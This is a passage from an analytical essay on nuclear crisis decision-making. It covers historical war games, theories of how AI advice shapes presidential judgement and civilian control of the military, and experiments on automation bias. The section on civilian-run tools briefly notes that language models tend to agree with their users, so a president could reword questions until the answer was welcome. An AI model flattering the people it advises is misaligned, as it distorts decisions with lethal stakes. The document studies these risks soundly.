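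Carter's decision that day is unknown because the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told participants to destroy any tapes and transcripts. The Archive thinks Carter probably ordered retaliation, but cannot tell whether he did so before or after the simulated warheads landed.

Reagan learned mostly from briefings. In November 1981 he took part in a simulated missile attack conference at the Pentagon, and in February 1982 he received a fuller briefing on the war plan. The briefing's outline said he would be told that he could exclude certain cities from an attack. But Frank Miller, a Pentagon official who later examined the plan, found that the targeting staff had defined "city" so that a strike meant to spare the cities would have obliterated them anyway. During the Ivy League exercise, Reagan visited the players on the first day and phoned them on the last to say "we pray to God that we never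 have to use the procedures".

The Archive does not know whether any later president has joined a drill like Carter's. A former senior Air Force officer told The Cipher Brief that presidents and defense secretaries are briefed on such games but do not normally play, because they may one day have to make the decision for real. Staying out protects their freedom to choose, and perhaps keeps an adversary from learning how they would choose, but it also means that the people who get the practice will never have to give the order.

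### Two groups of officials, two answers

The journalist Fred Kaplan revealed in *The Bomb* (2020) that two groups on President Obama's National Security Council considered much the same crisis in 2016 and reached opposite conclusions. In the scenario, Russia invades a Baltic country, NATO pushes the Russian troops back, and Russia fires a low-yield nuclear weapon at NATO forces or a base in Germany.

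The first group consisted of the deputy heads of departments and agencies. They started by asking which nuclear weapon to use and where. Then Colin Kahl, Vice President Joe Biden's security adviser according to The Insider, argued that Russia had just broken a taboo that had held since 1945 and that the United States could unite the world against Russia. NATO was winning with conventional weapons and could carry on. Military officials wanted a nuclear response, but after hours of discussion most of the group agreed with Kahl.

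A month later the cabinet secretaries and military chiefs considered the same question and quickly rejected that answer. They thought American credibility would collapse unless the United States answered a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. Kaplan told Stover (2020), in *Trump’s nuclear insecurities and other secrets from the author of “The Bomb”*, that neither group could say what a nuclear strike should hit or how it would help to win the war. The senior officials settled on military targets in Belarus, which had no part in the scenario's invasion. The game ended there. "Nobody wanted to play what happens next", Kaplan said in WJCT's *The threat of nuclear war hangs over the Russia-Ukraine crisis* (2022).

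The principals' rank may have made them more willing to use nuclear weapons, since cabinet members deal with allies and would have to answer for a broken promise. Time or personality could also explain the difference, because the deputies talked for hours and had one persuasive dissenter, while the principals decided quickly. Each group played only once, and the account comes from a single journalist, so the effect of rank cannot be separated from the others. The episode does show that experienced officials from the same administration had no settled answer to this situation, and that one adviser's argument could change the outcome.

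In February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper, unusually, played himself in a similar exercise at Strategic Command. In the scenario, Russia struck a NATO site with a low-yield nuclear weapon, and the stand-in president responded with one after consultations. The Pentagon briefed reporters the next day. The United States had just deployed a new low-yield warhead, so the department may have publicised the exercise as a message to Moscow. It did not disclose what followed the American strike. Several former participants told The Cipher Brief that such games often stop after the first exchange because nobody can predict, or wants to predict, what would happen next.

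### Why Cold War players held back

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly used the records of 26 American political-military games played between 1958 and 1972, many with senior officials. The players generally decided against launching nuclear weapons, even in a game called DETEX, whose designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons look attractive and safe to use.

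Pauly also searched the records for the reasons players gave. Ludvik (2019) gives the counts in a review of the study, *Article Review 120*. A single game could contain several reasons.

| Reason players gave for restraint | Games in which it appears (of 26) |
|---|---|
| Deterrence: the enemy might retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality: nuclear weapons were not needed or would not work | 9 |
| Reputation: the United States would be condemned | 8 |
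| Ethics: using them would be wrong | 3 |
| Precedent: others would feel free to use them | 1 |

Ludvik thinks roughly a quarter of the coding decisions are debatable. For example, players in a 1972 game said that nuclear weapons had no real role in such a limited fight and that nobody could promise the conflict would not escalate. Pauly coded this as deterrence, but the players could equally have been making a practical judgement. The scenarios raise a larger problem. The first game in the set is described only as a "Poland crisis", and if it resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, it is unsurprising that players did not use nuclear weapons.

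Ludvik thinks the scarcity of moral arguments suggests that few policymakers shared a nuclear taboo, but that goes somewhat too far. A player who worries that the world will condemn the United States is assuming that other people believe nuclear use is wrong, so the eight games in which reputation came up are partly evidence of the taboo. Officials may also avoid moral language in front of colleagues and still act on moral limits. But the records do undermine the simpler view that leaders find using nuclear weapons unthinkable. These players considered using them and mostly decided that it was dangerous or useless, so a different military situation, or an adviser with a more optimistic forecast, might have changed their minds.

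Pauly also found that the officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. Studies that use students or the general public to predict leaders' behaviour may therefore exaggerate the risk.

### When the command system may be compromised

Most of these games were played only once. Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran their International Crisis War Game repeatedly with different groups, changing only selected facts of the crisis. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), they report on 580 players. Each group acted as the cabinet of an invented nuclear-armed state in a worsening confrontation with another.

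Some groups learned that their own nuclear command, control and communications were vulnerable to hackers. Others learned that they had a cyber weapon, or "exploit", that could disable the other side's system. The rest had both the vulnerability and the weapon, or neither. Many strategists expected the vulnerable groups to be more dangerous, because a government that fears losing its ability to retaliate has a reason to fire first.

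Fear of a hacked command system did not immediately push players towards a nuclear first strike. The researchers were more worried about groups that had an exploit against the enemy's command system. These groups tended to trust the exploit, which encouraged more aggressive campaigns against the enemy's nuclear forces. A real opponent might interpret the loss of its command links as the start of a nuclear attack.

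The vulnerable groups responded in a slower but still risky way. Some moved to delegate launch authority to commanders in advance or to automate part of the response, so that retaliation would not depend on links that might fail. In the always/never dilemma, they chose "always". Players turned to automation because they doubted that a human order would get through, and they did not need to be told that machines make better decisions.

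Players in a game can delegate authority without facing the objections a real president would hear from lawyers, allies and Congress, so the experiment probably overstates how readily governments would delegate it. The comparison between groups is more trustworthy than any single choice, because the players in every group knew the crisis was invented.

### Fifteen minutes in virtual reality

The games described so far mostly involved groups with time to argue. Sharon Weiner of American University and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg used a virtual-reality simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit, to study how one person copes with a warning of incoming missiles. The participant wears a headset and plays the president. *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from Kütt's institute, IFSH, explains that early-warning systems report missiles heading for the United States and the president has 15 minutes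 to choose among retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 million and 45 million people. Advisers offer information and recommendations. At the end a military aide displays the launch codes, and the participant is not told what happens next.

According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt ran the simulation between September and December 2021 with Princeton students and with policy professionals in Washington, in one experiment and two "controlled observations". Kütt says in ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’* that the great majority of participants up to then had picked one of the three strikes on offer and "only very few decided not to respond". Weiner added that people felt they were deciding under uncertainty. The researchers concluded that a president in this position may not weigh costs and benefits in the way American nuclear policy assumes.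 They published transcripts of the sessions and follow-up interviews in *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) so that others can check this conclusion.

These participants were much more willing to launch than the officials in Pauly's records, but the two groups faced different questions. Pauly's players usually had to decide, as a group and over several days, whether to be the first to use nuclear weapons. In virtual reality, the attack already seemed to be under way, and each participant had to decide alone and quickly. The aide also offered three strike options, and people who are unsure tend to choose from the options they are given. A real president could choose to ride out the attack, but someone would have to raise that option within those 15 minutes.

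### Whether players behave as they would in a crisis

Everyone in these studies knew that no one would die. Kaplan thinks this makes it impossible to reproduce the crucial moment, when both sides see a real mushroom cloud. The sight might frighten them into talks or enrage them, and he does not claim to know which. Even before that point, players' choices could be biased in either direction. A player may fire out of curiosity or to keep the game interesting, or may hold back to avoid looking reckless in front of a superior.

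Defenders of these games reply that officials bring their real habits to them. During the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had recently taken part in Schelling's games, said the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". Pauly relies on this kind of testimony, and some of the players he studied, such as McGeorge Bundy, advised presidents in real nuclear crises. McNaughton was praising an exercise he had been involved in, but his comparison carries some weight because he made it during the crisis.

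Arguments, misunderstandings and trust in doctrine probably carry over from a war game to a real crisis, because players bring their usual ways of thinking to the game. In Proud Prophet, for example, Weinberger followed NATO's stages of escalation because they were established doctrine. The final decision to kill millions of people carries over least well, so the share of players who launch does not measure the probability of nuclear war.

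Repeated games with controlled differences are the best way around the problem, and they are well suited to studying AI advice. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* urges governments to fund such games to see how people and machines decide together under pressure. Researchers could plant the same error in two summaries, one written by staff and the other by a language model, then give each to half the groups and keep everything else the same.

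## Theories of what AI advice does to judgement and civilian control

Most claims about AI advisers in a nuclear crisis are still theories, and several contradict each other. Supporters expect an adviser to give a president more time and more options, while critics expect it to rush the president and hide some of the options. Researchers could look for evidence for or against each claim in war games, experiments or conventional wars.

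### Whether faster analysis leaves more time to think

Messmer argues that a model could find patterns in early-warning data faster than a person, which would give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. After a missile launch, the flight time sets the deadline, so if staff finish their assessment in six minutes instead of eight, the president has two more minutes to decide.

When no missile is in the air, a government may have no deadline, so if it finishes its analysis two days early, it can either think for two more days or attack two days sooner. Conventional war offers some evidence that it would attack sooner. Akita (2026) writes in *How AI speeds “kill chain” in US attacks on Iran* that AI shortened decision cycles and increased the pace of the fighting. A former senior military official told Defense One (2026) that after about two weeks of any conflict, forces are working through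 their target list and start demanding more targets. In that account, forces use the time that software saves to find more targets.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, expect current AI both to speed up escalation and to overwhelm leaders with information. The second claim is less obvious, because language models are good at summarising, but they also make reports easier to write, which may lead to more of them.

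Perimeter, the Soviet backup system, was an older form of automation meant to give leaders more time. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, explain that leaders could wait to see whether a warning was real if retaliation was assured even after their deaths. But the system also made it easier for a nuclear war to start by accident. Faster analysis does not assure retaliation, so the pressure to launch on warning would remain.

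People may also slow down to check the AI's advice. In a Taiwan crisis game hosted by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, leaders delayed decisions while they examined the reasoning behind AI recommendations. This would be sensible in a crisis that lasts several days, but with a missile in flight it could use up the minutes that the software had saved. Presenters at a workshop reported by FAS (2025) worried more about AI output meant to support a rapid decision than about output that people can check without time pressure.

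### Whether AI widens or narrows the view of an opponent

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argued in 2024 that AI could help leaders understand an adversary during a nuclear crisis. Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?* summarises their argument that AI offers an unemotional perspective and can help to untangle multiple motives, but that people should still make the decision because AI cannot feel fear or trust. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, Kennedy was sure that Khrushchev mainly wanted Berlin. A model asked to write the Soviet case might have included the defence of Cuba as a motive on the first day.

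An AI adviser in 1962 might have repeated what everyone around Kennedy already believed. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that an AI system trained on the doctrines and conventional wisdom of the Cold War might have decided to launch nuclear weapons in 1962 or 1983. That is an argument against letting AI decide, which Holmes and Wheeler also oppose, but the same training would affect its advice. The Joint Chiefs agreed on a massive air strike in 1962, and a model trained on their papers could well have recommended one.

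In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay makes a different case for AI, arguing that it can help map how a war might escalate. He gives a language model a body of doctrine, historical cases and war-game findings, requires it to weigh escalation against restraint, and runs the same crisis hundreds of times under varying conditions. He treats the results as a range of possible outcomes, not a forecast. He points out that nuclear theory rests on a few crises, some models and a limited number of games, so refusing to use AI means relying on narrower evidence. This is a fair point, but the runs are not independent evidence as separate crises would be, because they all start from the same documents and the model's same learned habits. Researchers can use them to explore what those assumptions imply, but not to test whether the assumptions are true.

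AI-generated scenarios could narrow what planners imagine. Forecasting estimates how likely an event is. Foresight, as planners use the word, means exploring possible futures without ranking them, so that fewer events come as a surprise. A language model can write a vivid scenario and attach a percentage to it, and a tired reader may then mistake it for a forecast. If the model repeatedly generates scenarios in which China answers a naval patrol with a nuclear weapon, planners may come to see that response as normal. The scenarios may lean that way because models learn from what people have written, and scholars write far more about wars than about crises that subsided.

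Software can also give an ambiguous act too definite a meaning. In 2025 Iran answered American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar in a way meant to avoid casualties, and human analysts recognised the restraint. A program that sorted events by type might have recorded only an attack. If both sides use such tools, one side may raise its alert level because its software predicts an attack, and the other side's software may then classify the higher alert as preparation for an attack.

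All of these mistakes can happen without a computer. Kissinger's group misread a pause in an airlift in 1973, and Weinberger followed NATO's stages of escalation because they were in the doctrine. The European Leadership Network's *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (2026) finds that mental shortcuts already distort judgement in crises and that AI tools add new biases. A fair test of AI advice therefore compares staff who have a tool with the same staff without it. An analyst can get ten innocent explanations of a troop movement from a model in seconds, but nobody knows how often an analyst who already suspects an attack would ask for them.

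### Fluent advice about events that have never happened

A planner at US Forces Japan used language models in real campaign planning and writes in War on the Rocks that the models made it much easier to produce an internally coherent plan, but could not settle which of two competing objectives should come first. A nuclear plan might aim both to stop an invasion and to avoid further escalation, and read so smoothly that nobody notices the two aims conflict.

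A single word can be similarly misleading. Depp and Scharre imagine an algorithm trained to detect a missile being fuelled. The label "fueling" may lead an analyst to look for more information, while "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion that the image alone does not support. Human staff also write overconfident summaries. Designers can set the wording of a label in advance, but free text is harder to control because the model generates new wording each time.

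Numerical estimates can look even more authoritative. *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) proposes models of Chinese decision-making that would estimate the odds of each response to an American strike. In Peters's invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model puts the chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan at 68 per cent, no response at 20 per cent, a nuclear attack on Guam at 10 per cent and a nuclear attack on Hawaii at 2 per cent. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input among others. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, concludes that if AI can predict such responses better than people, it is irresponsible not to use it.

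Nobody can find out whether this holds for nuclear responses. The last two figures add up to a 12 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation. If that were exactly right, each strike would have an 88 per cent chance of passing without nuclear retaliation, and 20 such strikes in a row would pass without it about 8 per cent of the time. A statistician using the usual 5 per cent threshold would need 24 in a row to reject the forecast. Researchers could score forecasts of conventional retaliation or of no response, which are common enough. But Messmer warns that data from peacetime and from crises differ, so forecasts that did well in milder confrontations might not do well in a nuclear crisis.

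Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told Breaking Defense (2025) that he would expect AI to "fail catastrophically" in a nuclear crisis because it cannot adapt to situations outside its training data. Models have since become much better at unfamiliar problems, so the claim that they cannot adapt is out of date. Still, nobody can measure how well a model handles a nuclear war, because there has never been one between two nuclear powers. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) adds that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning. If so, better engineering would reduce those risks but not remove them. An opponent may also try to mislead the AI, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* notes that protecting AI systems from manipulated input has proved very difficult.

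Like AI models, human advisers have no experience of nuclear war, and opponents deceive them too. Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Shanahan thinks there may be no better case for the precautionary principle, since no simulation captures the whole command system in a real crisis and exercises are "crucial, yet insufficient". Peters and Keay think doing without the tool also carries a risk. Precaution seems the better rule for advice during an attack, when there is no time to find a mistake, but it is less persuasive for planning, where staff can compare the model's work with their own and reject it.

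RSIS (2025) argues that a person told to launch would feel less pressure if AI had supported the decision, which would lower the threshold for launching. AI advice to wait could have the opposite effect, because an official who wanted to hold back could cite it as justification.

### Six advisers who use the same tool

Agreement among six advisers, like agreement between two warning sensors, is weaker evidence if they could all be wrong for the same reason. A president may still feel safer when the advisers agree.

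Suppose each of *n* advisers estimates something, such as the chance that an opponent will retaliate. Their errors average zero and have the same variance, *v*, a measure of how widely the errors spread. The correlation between any two advisers' errors is *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The average of the *n* estimates then has an error variance of

*v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

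The average of *k* fully independent advisers has a variance of *v*/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Six advisers with *r* = 0.6 are equivalent to 1.5 independent opinions (6/4). Adding more advisers hardly helps, because *k* cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 here.

| Correlation between errors | Independent opinions that six advisers are worth |
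|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Advisers who read the same AI summary would probably make more similar errors, but the summary might also make each of them more accurate. If the tool raised the correlation between their errors, *r*, from 0.1 to 0.6, it would have to cut each adviser's typical error by about 39 per cent to keep the group's average as accurate as before, which a very good tool might do. These correlations are invented, and human advisers are never fully independent, since they share briefings, doctrine and careers. The formula also leaves out any bias that all the advisers share, which averaging can't remove.

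A president needs advisers to notice what is wrong with a plan, as well as to provide judgements that can be averaged. If each of six advisers independently has a 30 per cent chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one does is 88 per cent. If all six depend on one summary, so that either all of them see the flaw or none do, the chance stays at 30 per cent. Relying on one summary would therefore weaken multiple advocacy, George's system of competing advisers, even if everyone still spoke freely.

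Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should adopt a "dual algorithm" rule, which would require two AI systems built on different algorithms and trained on different data. This copies the practice of confirming a missile attack with both satellites and radar, but two language models may have much more in common than those sensors because their training text may largely overlap. If their errors had a correlation of 0.6, two models would be equivalent to only 1.25 independent ones. Anyone relying on the models' agreement would first have to measure that correlation.

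### Who controls the tool

Civilian control depends partly on what civilians can find out. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) uses principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, whose work it cannot fully observe. In this case, political leaders are the principal and officers are the agent. An AI tool adds another layer of delegation. It has no intentions of its own, but biased training data or a badly defined objective can make its output differ from what political leaders want, and the officer presenting that output may be unable to explain it.

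Several people shape the options before a president sees them. The company that trains the model decides what it learns from and which requests it refuses. The office that runs the model chooses which documents it can search and writes its standing instructions. In 1962, an instruction to list ways of destroying the missiles in Cuba would have produced air strikes and an invasion, but probably not a trade for the missiles in Turkey. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* warns that a system that controls the number and variety of choices can steer people without their noticing.

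If the armed forces run the AI tool, civilians may find it harder to argue with them. Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, recalls that in 2003 General Eric Shinseki told the Senate that stabilising Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The Pentagon's civilian leaders dismissed the figure as "wildly off the mark", which they could do easily because it was one general's opinion. Echevarria expects that advice backed by AI analysis would be more credible and harder to overrule. Politicians would keep the final say in law but might defer to the military in practice, which would make Cohen's "unequal dialogue" between the two too equal for a democracy.

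Risa Brooks expects AI to make civilians more suspicious of military advice. In *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, published in War on the Rocks, Brooks recalls a 2016 match in which Google's Go program made a move so baffling that its opponent, the expert Lee Sedol, left the room to think about it. The program won the game. A civilian given equally strange military advice might discount it, fear that officers were hiding behind the technology, or consult another machine.

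Which theory is right probably depends on the tool's record. Echevarria assumes that people come to trust analytics that predict well, but no tool has a record of doing so in nuclear war. Officers might still trust a tool in a nuclear crisis because it had found targets well in a conventional campaign, even though it has no record in nuclear crises. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes that the risks countries take with AI in nuclear systems depend on beliefs about technical progress as well as on the progress itself. Officers would also have career reasons to follow the tool's advice. Echevarria imagines commanders censured for ignoring the official analytics, but also others dismissed for not recognizing when to ignore them.

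An AI tool run by civilians could help them ask the military better questions. With such a tool in October 1962, Kennedy might have known during his meeting with LeMay that the Soviet missiles were too big to hide in the woods. But a president who can always get answers from a private tool may stop inviting the generals. Language models tend to agree with their users, so a president could reword a question until it produced a welcome answer. The tool would also not make civilians fully independent of the military, because it would still need military data on radar tracks, enemy forces and the readiness of American units.

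If officers and civilians used the same AI tool, they would have equal information, which George considered a condition of good debate, but their errors would become more alike. With separate tools, their errors would be more independent, but each side could pick the analysis that suited it. Echevarria foresees an "analytics arms race" of this kind, in which the company with the best record becomes a third party to the dialogue.

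Companies may already be gaining influence. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes a Pentagon plan to put commercial language models such as Grok on its unclassified and classified networks, and argues that this shifts authority over decisions and control of information. According to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), keeping a person in the loop does not ensure human control if a supplier's system sets the limits of an operation by default. A supplier's limits could also prevent harm, for example if a model refused to help plan an attack on a city. But the supplier is unelected, and a president might not know that the refusal had removed an option.

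### What Scharre and Depp changed between 2024 and 2026

In January 2024 Depp and Scharre wrote mainly about AI inside nuclear operations. They argued that AI, used well, could improve early warning and help forces survive a first strike, but that without formal agreements states risked a "creeping automation" that could undermine nuclear stability. Automation bias, they warned, could also lead people in the loop to surrender their judgement to machines. They wanted the Pentagon to define its promise of human control more precisely, and asked whether a person could simply pass an algorithm's recommendation to the president or had to understand the data first.

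Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that, by June 2026, nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. The department was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and had used it to support intelligence and planning in Iran. They also saw modest progress on human control, because China had publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons.

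This is mainly a change of priorities. It makes AI in the launch system look less urgent and their question about algorithmic recommendations more urgent, because advice to a president begins in planning and intelligence.

### Predictions that evidence could refute

The US Army has tried generative AI in planning events and command exercises for several years, but Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, write that its true effect on human thinking and decisions is unexplored. The theories imply at least these predictions:

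- When AI shortens the analysis and nothing forces an early decision, teams will act sooner. If they spend the saved time on discussion, the critics are wrong about speed.
- Teams that use AI to write the opponent's case will identify more possible motives and make more offers than teams without it. If they settle on one explanation sooner, the tool is narrowing their view.
- People will miss more planted errors in a polished AI summary than in rough notes with the same content.
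- Advisers who share one tool will make more similar mistakes than advisers with different tools. Sharing could still be worthwhile if each adviser's own errors shrink enough.
- People will choose a nuclear strike more often, and feel less responsible for it, when AI recommends it than when a human adviser does.
- Civilians will overrule officers less often when AI analysis supports the officers' advice. Brooks's argument predicts the opposite when the officers cannot explain that analysis.

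## Experiments on people deciding alone, in groups and with AI advice

Researchers have hardly begun to test those predictions in nuclear settings, but they have run experiments on some of the underlying assumptions, such as whether groups correct individuals' mistakes and how often people follow bad advice from a machine. In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assign people different versions of the same situation, so if their answers differ by too much to be chance, the difference comes from the version they saw.

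### Decisions without AI

Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) describes a survey experiment on whether Americans would support using a nuclear bomb to save their own soldiers' lives. In the scenario, Iran has attacked an American aircraft carrier and the United States has invaded. The president can push on to Tehran, which would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. Among participants told that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, about 56 per cent preferred it to the ground war. Among those told that it would kill two million, about 48 per cent did. Nearly 60 per cent of each group said they would approve if the government dropped the bomb.

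Increasing the number of civilian deaths in the scenario twentyfold changed participants' preferences by only about eight percentage points. This weakens the case for relying on a strong public taboo against nuclear weapons. But the scenario offered only two ways to win the war, and participants had to accept its casualty estimates. A president would get such estimates from staff, perhaps with the help of software, and could ask for a third option.

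A president also has advisers, who are supposed to correct one person's biases. Joshua Kertzer and colleagues tested this in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) with three biases that tend to make people more warlike. The first, reactive devaluation, is thinking less of a proposal because an opponent made it. The second, intentionality bias, is the tendency to assume that someone who did harm meant to do it, as Kennedy's advisers mostly did when a Soviet missile shot down the U-2 over Cuba. The third is a willingness to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, which could tempt a government that is losing a war to escalate.

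In three large experiments, people decided alone, in small groups where a leader made the choice, or in small groups where members decided as equals. Both kinds of group were about as biased as the individuals. Diverse groups were no less biased than homogeneous ones, and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette, in *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022), that group deliberation was unlikely to reduce this kind of risk-taking.

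Adding advisers cannot remove a bias they all share. Kertzer's groups discussed choices on which most people lean the same way, so members had few dissenters to learn from.

The groups were strangers with little time and no expertise, so the result does not refute Janis or George, whose theories concern how a leader runs a group over days. In 2016, one adviser persuaded most of Obama's deputies to drop a nuclear response after hours of argument. But the experimental result does undermine the assumption that a six-person conference call is safer than one person deciding alone. The call is safer only if someone on it sees the situation differently, and an AI tool could either offer a different view or make one less likely.

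### Why people trust machines too much or too little

Automation bias can begin as a sensible habit. A system is usually right, and checking it takes time and effort, so the person using it checks less and less and eventually misses a mistake. Psychologists distinguish between errors of commission, in which the person acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the person fails to act because the system raised no alarm.

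A more accurate system can make people worse at catching its mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose that a tool is wrong once in 100 reports and an alert officer catches 90 per cent of the mistakes. Then one report in 1,000 is wrong and gets past the officer. If a new version is wrong only once in 200 reports, but the officer relaxes and catches just half of the mistakes, one in 400 gets through. These invented numbers show how an upgrade could increase the errors that reach a commander.

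Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. It often begins when people see the machine fail. They may then stop using it, even though it still makes fewer mistakes than they do. People are also more prone to algorithm aversion when they are confident in their own ability, and they can be when they know nothing about the technology.

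Relying too much on automation and rejecting its correct output have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to faulty automated tracking and identification, and partly to the crews' established practice of leaving the automated settings on. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

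It is unclear whether people would rely on AI advice more or less after a missile warning. Research on automation bias suggests that people lean on machines more when they are short of time, while research on algorithm aversion suggests that they become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. A president with six minutes to decide on a nuclear strike would face both conditions in extreme form, and no experiment has combined time pressure and stakes at anything like that level.

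### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024, is the largest on this subject in a military setting. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city dwellers.

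Each person had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real rounds, in which they had either ten or seven seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most of the real rounds, after they answered, they received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time regardless of how they described the adviser.

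People switched in about 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The researchers scored everyone's background in AI by combining their factual knowledge of it, how much they had heard about it, and their experience of using it or of programming. Switching after AI advice was more common among people with higher scores, up to a point, and then became less common.

| Measure of AI background | Switching rate at the lowest level | Highest switching rate | Switching rate at the top level |
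|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Factual knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn see a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On this view, complete beginners distrust AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and the best informed know when to question it. The last claim has some support. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of answer switches that corrected a mistake rather than created one rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased.

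The curve is less certain than the sample size suggests, because only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, leaving few respondents at its upper end. Switching also measures all reliance on advice, including reliance that is not a mistake. The task was hard enough that the average person identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Someone who cannot tell the planes apart has no good reason to reject advice, so some of what looks like automation bias was probably people sensibly accepting advice because they did not know the answer.

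Skill and self-confidence affected how often people switched their answers after receiving advice. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got them all right. The most skilled group also distinguished more between sources of advice, switching about 20 per cent of the time for a well-tested algorithm, 16 per cent for one still in testing and 24 per cent for a well-trained human analyst. The least skilled followed the human analyst just as often. People might therefore resist an AI system's conclusion less if a general presented it as a personal judgement.

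### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets could have shown more automation bias, because they learn to value speed and may have to rely on such systems in combat, or less, because they also study AI and its limits.

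The cadets made fewer errors of commission than the public. In the easier rounds where an algorithm gave advice, they switched to a wrong answer on its recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the public. These figures understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the advice was correct in about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for a cadet and 18.2 per cent for a member of the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI. The cadets' result comes from just 20 mistakes.

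Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent), and whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. The young people in the public sample hardly responded to either description. In the survey questions, the cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but more doubtful that AI is more accurate than people.

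Kahn and colleagues think that military education probably helps, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets identified 77 per cent of practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public. They were also all at one selective American academy, and took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was far more familiar. The statistical adjustment accounts for some of these differences. Once the analysis took account of being a cadet, neither AI background nor practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice, which counts against the training explanation. The researchers did not measure whatever made the cadets harder to mislead.

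A second finding, that both groups were much more prone to aversion than to bias, is weaker. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent. They seem to have counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice as rejecting it. The cadets' figures cover 516 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, or about 524), so they appear to include rounds in which the cadet was right from the start and the algorithm agreed. Keeping a correct answer is not aversion, so the true rate must be lower, perhaps much lower.

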